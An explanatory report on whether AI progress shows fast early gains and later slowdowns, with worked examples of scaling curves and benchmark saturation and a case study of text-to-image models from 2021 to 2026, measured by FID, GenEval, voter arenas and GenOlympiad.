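# Fast early gains and slower later ones in AI: image generators and five other cases

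## What counts as fast or slow progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, playing chess, driving a car or answering a question. Researchers usually track progress in AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score each new system. Most of today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the program's errors on many examples.

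Observers often say that AI systems produce striking results soon after a new method appears, but that improvement then slows, with each later system only a little better than the one before. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a recent newsletter article about the programs behind chatbots, makes the milder claim that improvement is incremental and that unforeseen breakthroughs may drive future progress.

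The pattern mixes three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Systems impress people early. This is a claim about an audience, and it depends on what the audience expected beforehand.
- A measure later rises more slowly. To check this, one has to name the measure and the dates. A fast phase is a period in which the measure rises quickly, and a slow phase is a later period in which the same measure rises much less per year.
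- The method has run out, so that more work on it would bring little. A slow phase alone does not establish this, because developers may have stopped spending, or the test may have few questions left to get right.

Any of these can be true without the others. People may be amazed by a program because they have seen nothing like it, while its score keeps rising at the same rate for years. A method can also reach its limit without a slowdown appearing in the record, if a better method replaces it in time.

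### Compute, technique and efficiency

Whether a method can keep improving depends on where its gains came from. One source is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates it as six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

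A technique is any change of method, as opposed to more compute for the same method. It may be a new architecture (the layout of the network), a new training objective, better preparation of the data or an added component. For the car, an example is replacing a petrol engine with a hybrid one.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer technique needs to match an older one's result. If a petrol car needs 60 litres for a trip and a hybrid needs 20, the efficiency gain is threefold, and 60 litres takes the hybrid as far as 180 would take the petrol car. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the equivalent of those 180 litres "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

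Researchers usually estimate the gain from better techniques indirectly, as the improvement that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The resulting estimates are imprecise. An Epoch AI newsletter post gives its author's best guess as a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

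The proportion of compute that a better technique saves can vary with size, though the simplest models assume it is constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes that assumption in its main estimate, where new techniques shift the whole line relating capability to the logarithm of compute, but it also considers techniques that change the slope. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found such a case by experiment. They trained small language models using the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, and the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

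Extending those lines to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gain comes from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and data. They are extrapolating a long way from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and they warn that the estimate is sensitive to the slope they measured for the LSTM. If the estimate is roughly right, gains from technique cannot be fully separated from growth in compute, because a technique from 2017 can yield larger efficiency gains for years simply because developers build bigger models with it. The choice of baseline matters just as much. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern Transformers grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at a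 constant twofold advantage when measured against a plainer Transformer.

### Three curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold each year, or doubled about every six months. Exponential growth has no upper limit and no turning point.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, has both. Its formula is

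K/(1+e^(-r(t-t0)))

where t is time, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the inflection point, the moment at which growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At t0 the curve stands at exactly half its ceiling. Suppose that K is 100, r is 1 per year and t0 is year five. The value is 0.7 at the start, 4.7 after two years, 27 after four and 50 after five. It then reaches 73, 88 and 95 in the next three years. A pure exponential with nearly the same starting value stands at 5.0 after two years, so that almost any noise in the data would conceal the difference, but it has reached 100 by year five. This is why forecasters find it hard to estimate a ceiling from early data: until the inflection point is close, very different ceilings fit about equally well.

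An S-curve also starts slowly, which the popular pattern leaves out. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2024) describes years of initial progress before generative AI (systems that produce text or pictures) accelerated rapidly. Progress looks fast from the start mainly to people who first notice a technology on the steep part of its curve.

The power law relates error to a resource, where the other two curves relate a quantity to time. A common form is

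error = a*C^(-b)+c

Here C is training compute, a sets the scale, b is the exponent, and c is the floor, the error that remains no matter how much compute is added. The error above the floor is called the reducible error. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually of this form, that relates a model's error to its compute, size or data.

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Error here means the loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Ten to the power of -0.05 is 0.89, so ten times the compute removes about 11 per cent of the reducible error, and a hundred times the compute removes about 21 per cent. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

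Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing compute. A developer who multiplies compute by ten every year cuts the reducible error by 11 per cent every year. Another developer starts with one unit of compute and adds one unit a year. The first added unit doubles the compute and cuts the reducible error by 3.4 per cent, but the next cut of that size takes two years and the one after that takes four. The second developer's progress slows even though the method works exactly as it did before.

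The 11 per cent is probably too low, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. Gundlach and colleagues, who subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss, got 0.093 for their Transformers, and they list results from other groups between 0.092 and 0.154. Differences in data and in how text is split into tokens may explain part of that spread. With an exponent of 0.093, ten times the compute removes 19 per cent of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute. With 0.154, ten times the compute removes 30 per cent, and halving takes about 90 times. The total error falls by a smaller percentage because the floor does not change. With an exponent of 0.093 and a floor of 1.9, ten times the compute lowers a loss of 3.0 to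 about 2.8, a drop of 7 per cent.

With the floor subtracted, a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but that line may not hold beyond the data it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that slopes differ from one range to another and treats the law as a local description of data. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but they noted that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

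The claim that a method has run out of room to improve means different things on these curves. Near the ceiling of an S-curve, further effort brings almost no improvement. A method on a power law, well above its floor, can still improve, but the effort required multiplies with each step.

### Scores with a ceiling

A percentage score cannot pass 100, and that limit alone can make progress appear to slow. For example, the accuracy of an image classifier, a program that names the object in a photograph, might rise from 84 per cent to 92, 96 and 98 in equal intervals. The gains shrink from eight points to four and then two, but the error rate halves each time, from 16 per cent to 8, 4 and 2, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

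A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading systems are just as hard to tell apart but score well below the maximum. Stagnation may come from noise, a faulty test or a limit of current models, and a new technique may end it. The highest achievable score can be below 100 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often fail have checks that reject working solutions.

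One index measures how hard it is to tell the five best models on a benchmark apart by their scores. It equals e^(-R^2), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

The index can be high even on a test that all the leading models do badly on, because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. It also depends on how much weight a large test gets. On a 1,000-question test where the leader scores 95 per cent and the fifth model 93, the index is 0.89 at the default setting and 0.03 if every question counts at full weight. When Akhtar and colleagues gave every question full weight across their whole set, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18 per cent of them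 stayed in the same one of five bands. Larger tests also tended to be less saturated, so some apparent plateaus may be due to a shortage of questions.

A benchmark can also distort progress when scores are far from the ceiling. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If 60 of them depended on a single missing skill, a model that acquired it would gain 20 percentage points, and on a chart this would look the same as a general leap in mathematical ability. If a test has many problems of similar difficulty, perfectly even improvement can appear as a fast phase with slow ones on either side. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that any statement about the size of an advance needs a scale whose units always represent the same amount of improvement, just as degrees Celsius are equal steps in temperature, and that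 no such scale exists for AI capability. On that view, progress can be called slow only on a particular measure.

### Ratings against rivals

A rating against rivals has no built-in maximum. The best known is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players and which also serves to rank AI models when people vote between two answers or two pictures. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of contests that A wins, counting a draw as half a win, is

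1/(1+10^((R_B-R_A)/400))

With a lead of 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(-0.25), or 0.56, and A's share is 1/1.56, about 64 per cent. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. After each contest, points move from the loser to the winner in proportion to how surprising the result was. In a system that moves at most 20 points per game, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 7 by winning and loses about 13 by losing.

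The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the scale has no top. The formula is a logistic curve, with the rating difference in place of time. The table shows an imaginary program that gains 100 points a year while its opponent's rating stays the same.

| Year | Rating lead | Share of contests won | Gain in share over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 100 | 64% | 14 points |
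| 2 | 200 | 76% | 12 points |
| 3 | 300 | 85% | 9 points |
| 4 | 400 | 91% | 6 points |
| 5 | 500 | 95% | 4 points |
| 6 | 600 | 97% | 2 points |

The program's progress never slows when measured by its rating, but it slows around the fourth year when measured by its win rate, even though both columns come from the same games.

Ratings can mislead in the other direction, because an Elo lead gives a model's odds of winning a comparison but not why it wins. Text-to-image models, for example, produce pictures from a written prompt. If voters choose between two pictures by their looks, a model can rise in the rankings for years by rendering finer light and texture, without getting any better at putting a red sphere on a blue cube when the prompt asks for one.

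## Image generators from 2021 to 2026: what the measurements show

Researchers built the first text-to-image models around 2016, but interest surged only in 2021 with OpenAI's DALL-E (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, *GenEval*, 2023). DALL-E was an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Many of its successors are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains.

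| Year | Notable releases |
|---|---|
| 2021 | DALL-E, GLIDE (OpenAI) |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI); Imagen, Parti (Google); Stable Diffusion; Midjourney |
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL (Stability AI); IF-XL (DeepFloyd); DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) |
| 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 (Stability AI); FLUX.1 (Black Forest Labs) |
| 2025 | GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 (OpenAI); Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro (Google); Qwen-Image (Alibaba); HunyuanImage 2.1 (Tencent) |
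| 2026 | GPT-Image-2 and 2.5 (OpenAI); Nano Banana 2 (Google); Qwen-Image-2.0 (Alibaba); Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) |

No single measure covers all six years. Researchers scored the models of 2021 and 2022 mainly by how realistic their pictures were. From 2023 they relied more on automatic checks of whether a picture matched its prompt, and on public votes.

### FID and the models of 2021 and 2022

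The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. Inception V3, an image classifier, turns each picture into a list of numbers called features, which describe its content. The calculation treats each collection as a bell-shaped cloud of points and measures how far apart the two clouds lie. *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025) gives the formula:

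FID = |m - m_w|^2 + Tr(S + S_w - 2(S S_w)^(1/2))

Here m and S are the mean and covariance of the features in one collection, m_w and S_w are those in the other, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated pictures have 6 and 3, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two collections have the same mean and covariance.

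To apply FID to text-to-image models, researchers take photographs that already have captions, generate a new picture from each caption and compare the two sets, as *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) describes. The usual source was MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. A zero-shot score belongs to a model that did not train on that collection. The developers of five early models reported these zero-shot scores:

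| Model | Announced | FID on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | January 2021 | about 28 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | 7.23 |

The distance fell by about three quarters in 16 months and then hardly changed over the next month, which is too short a period to count as a slow phase. That month separates Imagen, which cut the best score by 30 per cent, from Parti. Google built both models, and Parti, which is autoregressive, was more an alternative to Imagen, a diffusion model, than a successor.

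The difference between the last two scores is also smaller than the expected noise. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators to measure how much FID varies by chance. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new pictures from one finished network. They advise treating any gap below about 1.3 per cent as inconclusive, and Imagen and Parti are 0.6 per cent apart. Their networks were smaller and drew a named category of object, so the threshold may not carry over exactly, but the gap is still too small to rank the two models safely.

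FID also ignores the prompt, which is a worse defect for this purpose. Reassigning each of a model's pictures to a different caption would not change its FID. Ghosh and colleagues give this as a reason for building a different kind of test. FID remains common in research on how to train generators, and Dufour and colleagues still call it the "de facto arbiter" of image generation in 2026. It lost its place mainly as a way to compare text-to-image models, once the question became whether they draw what the user asked for.

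### GenEval and the drift of an automatic grader

Ghosh and colleagues designed GenEval to answer that question for simple scenes. Its 553 prompts fall into six tasks: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects, each in a different colour. The last two tasks use compositional prompts, which assign properties or relations to several objects. Such prompts later became the subject of a public bet. An object detector, a program that outlines and names the things in a picture, checks whether the picture has the right objects, in the right number and position. A second program, CLIP, which matches pictures with words, checks the colours. A picture passes only if every element is right, and the overall score is the average over the six tasks.

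In a trial on 1,200 pictures, GenEval's ratings matched those of human annotators 83 per cent of the time, while the annotators matched one another 88 per cent of the time. The best model of 2023, IF-XL, scored 0.61 on GenEval, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.50. No model in the study got more than 15 per cent of positions or 35 per cent of colour pairs right.

Recent models score about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). Some of the highest scores come from systems built around a model. *RAISE* (2026), for example, reports 0.94 for a procedure that checks each picture against a list of requirements and then revises it, with no further training. The rise from 0.61 to about 0.90 means that failures fell from 39 per cent to about 10 per cent.

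At that level, GenEval scores no longer reflect improvements that people see easily. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, compares six recent models and finds that GPT-Image-2, the favourite of human voters, ranks only in the middle on GenEval. The released version of Boogu scored 0.85, while a weaker experimental version scored 0.92. Any small gap between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2 on such a test is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's progress had slowed. When professional annotators rated both models from 1 to 10 for *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-1 received 5.25 and GPT-Image-2 9.10.

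In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to GenEval's grader. They ran eight models on all 553 prompts, asked three people to judge each picture, and compared the majority verdict with the grader's. For six of the models, they also tested fuller descriptions that a language model had written from the short original prompts. The table shows seven of the eight models.

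| Model | Released | GenEval's score | Human score | Human score with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| Bagel | May 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
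| Nano Banana | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

For the two oldest models, the automatic and human scores are within about three points of each other. For Google's Nano Banana (also called Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), the automatic score is 17.7 points below the human score. The automatic scores rank it behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people judged it the best of the eight models. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on a fixed set of photographs, and newer models produce pictures that differ from the ones Ghosh and colleagues used to check it. For instance, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table may fail because the objects' outlines overlap too much.

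Two later studies support this, with some reservations. In *EPIC* (2026), a language model re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and accepted 190. The audit did not re-examine pictures that had passed, so it could not find bad pictures marked as good. *SANEval* (2026) compared several automatic graders with human ratings and found a correlation of -0.030 for GenEval, which is effectively zero. Its own grader reached only 0.222, so the problem extends beyond one outdated test.

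The human scores give a better record of progress than GenEval's own scores. With the original prompts, the failure rate fell from 57.5 per cent in 2022 to 6.9 per cent in 2025, and the score rose by 20 points between FLUX.1 [dev] and Nano Banana. With rewritten prompts, the test has been saturated since August 2024, when FLUX.1 [dev] reached 95.3 per cent. The best model a year later scored only 1.4 points higher. It seems that FLUX.1 could already draw most of these scenes when the prompt spelled them out, and that much of the later gain on the original prompts came from models no longer needing such detailed prompts.

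Kamath and colleagues wrote a harder replacement, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts. Each prompt combines three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Human judges found that the best models drew 85.3 per cent of the atoms correctly, but no model got every atom right in more than 35.8 per cent of the prompts.

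Most of the gap between those two figures could arise because a prompt counts as complete only if every atom is correct. A model that drew each atom correctly with a probability of 0.853, independently of the others, would complete 62 per cent of the three-atom prompts, 20 per cent of the ten-atom prompts and 38 per cent overall, close to the observed 35.8 per cent. If the same model improved by about ten points, to 95 per cent of atoms, it would complete 72 per cent of the prompts, almost double its earlier score.

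### Voter arenas

An arena ranks models by public preference. On LMArena, one of the largest, a user sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks the better one without knowing which models made them, as *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains. The operator turns the votes into Elo ratings. *Boogu-Image-0.1* describes a private arena that copied this procedure with 1,200 prompts, nine models and about 4,000 votes. The private arena ranked the models it shared with LMArena in the same order, which suggests that rankings by vote are fairly reproducible.

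It is harder to say what the votes measure. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million choices between two pictures, and told annotators to weigh beauty, fidelity to the prompt and overall coherence together. They admitted only annotators who agreed with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs, and showed each pair to between 9 and 19 people. Average agreement was 76.5 per cent, compared with 59.9 per cent in an earlier collection. When both pictures are good, taste may decide the vote, in which case a better model wins by less than its improvement would suggest.

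Comparing ratings across dates can be misleading. In September 2025, Qwen-Image had a rating of 1068 in a table from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own arena. In April 2026, its successor, Qwen-Image-2.0, had a rating of 1168 on LMArena. The 100-point difference does not measure the improvement between the two versions, because the voters, prompts, rival models and zero point of the scale were all different.

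Even within one arena, an unchanged model can lose points. Votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the operator has to set the overall level in some other way, for example by keeping the average at 1,000. Suppose three models are rated 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and a new model proves 300 points stronger than the best of them. Its rating of 1,400 raises the average to 1,100, so the operator subtracts 100 points from every model. The oldest model drops from 900 to 800, although its pictures and its odds against the other two original models have not changed.

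Voters can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied pairs of unchanged language models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Of the 18 models with enough votes, 17 appeared to be getting worse. After subtracting the shift common to all the other pairs, the average trend was 0.19 points. The study did not cover images, but people who look at generated images every day may well become harder to please in the same way.

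A single table from one date avoids most of these problems, because every model in it faces the same scale. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, reproduce the Artificial Analysis table of September 2025 for 16 open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. Arranging them by release date gives the following sequence of record holders:

| Model | Released | Rating in September 2025 | Gain per year since the previous record |
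|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 838 | – |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 1044 | about 190 |
| HiDream-I1-Dev | April 2025 | 1079 | about 53 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | September 2025 | 1101 | about 53 |

This is a real slowdown by the definition used here, because the same measure rose at little more than a quarter of its earlier rate. The Elo formula implies that voters would prefer FLUX.1 to Stable Diffusion XL in 77 per cent of comparisons, but HunyuanImage 2.1 to FLUX.1 in only 58 per cent. Most new models did not beat the record, since seven of the 11 models from 2025 in the table have lower ratings than FLUX.1 [dev]. But the sequence has only four points and leaves out the closed commercial models, where OpenAI and Google made their largest advances.

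Together, the table and the human scores on GenEval also confirm that voters reward something other than prompt-following. Bagel drew 87.7 per cent of the GenEval scenes correctly and FLUX.1 [dev] only 73.1, yet Bagel's rating is 132 points lower. Qwen-Image followed prompts far better than FLUX.1, but its rating was just 24 points higher. Gains in ratings slowed while prompt-following was still improving quickly.

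For closed models, the closest equivalent to a dated table is the set of annotators' scores in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, because professionals rated all 18 models for the same study in 2026. OpenAI's three successive models scored 5.25, 7.43 and 9.10. Alibaba's scores rose from 2.70 for Qwen-Image to 5.45 for its next version and 6.99 for Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro. These scores show no sign of a slow phase, although the scale ends at 10, so the next OpenAI model can't score much higher. The annotators ranked Alibaba's best model fifth, behind two from OpenAI and two from Google, which is some evidence that the benchmark is neutral even though it shares its name with Alibaba's models.

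The benchmark's automatic grader shows smaller differences between the same models than the human annotators did. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports automatic scores of 54 out of 100 for GPT-Image-1 and 65 for GPT-Image-2. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) gives 49.23, 52.06, 55.23 and 57.84 for successive stages of Alibaba's model, a gain of about three points at each step. The human annotators' score had doubled at the first of those steps.

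### GenOlympiad: prompts chosen because models fail them

By 2026 the leading models had little room left to improve on easy prompts, so Hu and colleagues assembled GenOlympiad, a set of 801 prompts meant to test the limits of the best models. One prompt asks for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and another asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

The prompts cover nine abilities, four of which need explaining. Latent computation means working out something the prompt doesn't state, such as which numbers dice must show. Symbolic systems include circuit diagrams, sheet music and chemical structures. Counterfactual instructions contradict common sense, as when a football team celebrates finishing last. Long-range consistency requires distant parts of a picture to agree, such as a character's clothes in every panel of a comic.

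Grading happens in stages:

- A program puts easy questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret pictures. For the dice, one of them is whether the top faces are clearly visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero.
- For most hard questions, the program marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around every die or extending the line of the compass needle. Gemini checks the marks, and the program redraws them if they are wrong.
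- Ordinary code then does the counting, adding or measuring.
- The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which every hard question passes. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

Hu and colleagues compared the grader's results with the judgements of 41 people on 365 questions, and found that the two agreed on 95.3 per cent. On 117 questions that needed drawn evidence, the grader agreed with people 91.5 per cent of the time, but Gemini agreed with them only 68.4 per cent of the time when it answered directly from the picture, without that evidence. In 13 of the 17 disagreements overall, people passed a picture and the grader failed it, so the grader is slightly too strict.

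OpenAI's four successive models have strict scores of 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9 and relaxed scores of 14.9, 15.8, 23.4 and 29.6. Nano Banana Pro leads the image models with 23.9 strict and 40.0 relaxed. Seedream 5.0 Pro has a strict score of 15.1, level with GPT-Image-2.5, and Nano Banana 2 has 12.4. The best downloadable models reach only 3.5, and FLUX.2 [dev] has the same strict score as FLUX.1 [dev].

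The scores of OpenAI's successive models rose by 0.8, 4.2 and then 4.7 points, but the way Hu and colleagues chose the prompts probably exaggerates this acceleration. They started from about 1,600 ideas, mostly generated by a language model, and kept those on which five image models did badly on average. The five included GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 but not GPT-Image-1 or GPT-Image-2.5. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this selection lowers the scores of the models used for it. The true gain from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-1.5 is therefore probably larger than 0.8 points, and the true gain from GPT-Image-2 to GPT-Image-2.5 is probably smaller than 4.7.

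The grader also leaves out tasks when it cannot establish the evidence, and it leaves out more of them for weaker models. If most of those unreadable pictures were failures, the weaker models' scores are too high and the true gaps between models are wider than reported. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gaps.

The gains vary widely across the nine abilities. The last column shows a second set of results for GPT-Image-2.5, produced after GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrote each prompt without changing its requirements.

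| Ability (strict score) | GPT-Image-1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the picture | 11.4 | 10.1 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Counterfactual instructions | 7.0 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Symbolic systems | 10.5 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 30.4 |
| World knowledge | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Physical consistency | 5.1 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Quantity and precision | 2.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 24.3 |
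| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 1.3 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| Latent computation | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Long-range consistency | 2.6 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 27.2 |
| Overall | 5.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Text and spatial reasoning improved by 17 points or more over the four releases, while world knowledge, physical consistency and latent computation improved by less than four. Even those small gains are uncertain. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, the overall score barely changed, from 14.9 to 14.2, but the symbolic systems score fell from 20.5 to 13.5 and the world knowledge score rose from 6.8 to 11.5. The weak spots also differ by developer. Google's latent computation score rose from 8.7 with Nano Banana to 38.1 with Nano Banana Pro.

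Rewriting the prompts raised the overall strict score by 18.1 points, nearly twice the 9.7 points that separate GPT-Image-1 from GPT-Image-2.5. Most of the effect probably comes from moving the reasoning out of the image model. A language model can work out a set of dice that adds up to 131 and specify the face of each one, so that the image model only has to draw them. Rewriting helped most with latent computation, where the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The spatial reasoning score did not improve, perhaps because correct perspective is hard to put into words. The gain also depended heavily on the rewriter. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built specifically for rewriting prompts, left the overall score at 15.1.

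Hu and colleagues also had language models draw by writing code. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 40.5, well above every image model. An automatic judge rated its pictures less attractive, giving them an average of 4.61 out of 10, against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Much of what image generators lack on GenOlympiad is therefore reasoning that language models can already do.

### Where progress slowed

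Three of these measures overlap between August 2024 and the late summer of 2025, and they show fast, flat and slow progress respectively. Scores from human judges rose by 20 points on the original GenEval prompts, but by only 1.4 points on rewritten prompts because those scores were already close to the maximum. Over roughly the same period, the best voter rating among downloadable models rose about a quarter as fast as before.

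Only the voter ratings show a slow phase that a ceiling does not explain, and they cover only downloadable models up to September 2025. The flat stretch at the end of the FID series lasts one month. For closed models, the professional ratings rose steeply into 2026, and each new OpenAI model did better on GenOlympiad than the one before. Only the best GenOlympiad score by an image model has not changed in 2026. Nano Banana Pro, released in 2025, still holds it, nine points ahead of any newer image model.

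## Image generators: more compute or new techniques

Image generators improved after 2021 because developers used more training compute and changed their methods. A few experiments, most of them on diffusion models, varied one of these while holding the other fixed.

### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real picture, mixes random noise into it and has a neural network estimate how to undo the damage. According to Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Abra*, a version known as flow matching has largely replaced the original recipe. Its mixture is

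x_t = (1-t)*x_0 + t*e

where x_0 is the clean picture, e is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The network receives x_t, t and the caption, and predicts the difference e - x_0. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

Suppose one pixel has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of -0.4. Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2, and the correct prediction is -1.2. Subtracting half of -1.2 from 0.2 gives back 0.8.

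To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1, uses the network's prediction to take a small step towards t = 0, and repeats. Chickering and colleagues use 50 steps. The early steps set the layout, and the later ones add detail. A single large step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with countless pictures and the network predicts something like their average. This ambiguity also keeps the training loss above zero even for a perfect network, which matters for the scaling laws below.

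### What each technique added

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a caption. Contrastive training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and caption match and less similar when they don't. The survey *RenAIssance* (2023) describes how early diffusion models such as GLIDE used CLIP to steer image generation. Multiplying the two lists together gives a score for how well the half-finished picture fits the prompt, and the program adjusts the picture slightly to raise the score.

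Classifier-free guidance made the second model unnecessary. The developer hides the caption in some training examples, about 10 per cent in Google's Imagen, so that one network learns to predict with and without a prompt. At each step the program runs both ways and exaggerates the difference:

guided = w*(with prompt) + (1-w)*(without prompt)

If the network predicts a brightness of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.5 without it, a guidance weight of 3 gives 0.8. A weight of 8 gives 1.3, although brightness in the training pictures never exceeds 1. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), the Imagen paper, traced the garish colours of strongly guided pictures to this overshoot and fixed it by rescaling the values at every step. Imagen could then use stronger guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely.

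Latent diffusion saves compute. A separate network first compresses the picture, the diffusion model works on the compressed version, and a decoder restores the full picture. In one common set-up, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours shrinks from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, a factor of 48.

The next change was in how the model processes the prompt. Imagen used the 4.6-billion-parameter encoder of T5-XXL, a language model Google had trained only on text. The encoder's parameters stayed frozen while the image network learned to use its output for each word. Newer systems often use language models that can also process images.

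Developers also now use vision-language models to write new captions, from short phrases to long descriptions, because the text that accompanies pictures on the web is often vague or wrong. *Boogu-Image-0.1* argues that a model is unlikely to learn an ability that its captions never describe. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that denser and more varied captions made models follow prompts better and learn more efficiently. In its tests with up to 600 million pictures, the quality and diversity of the collection mattered more than its size.

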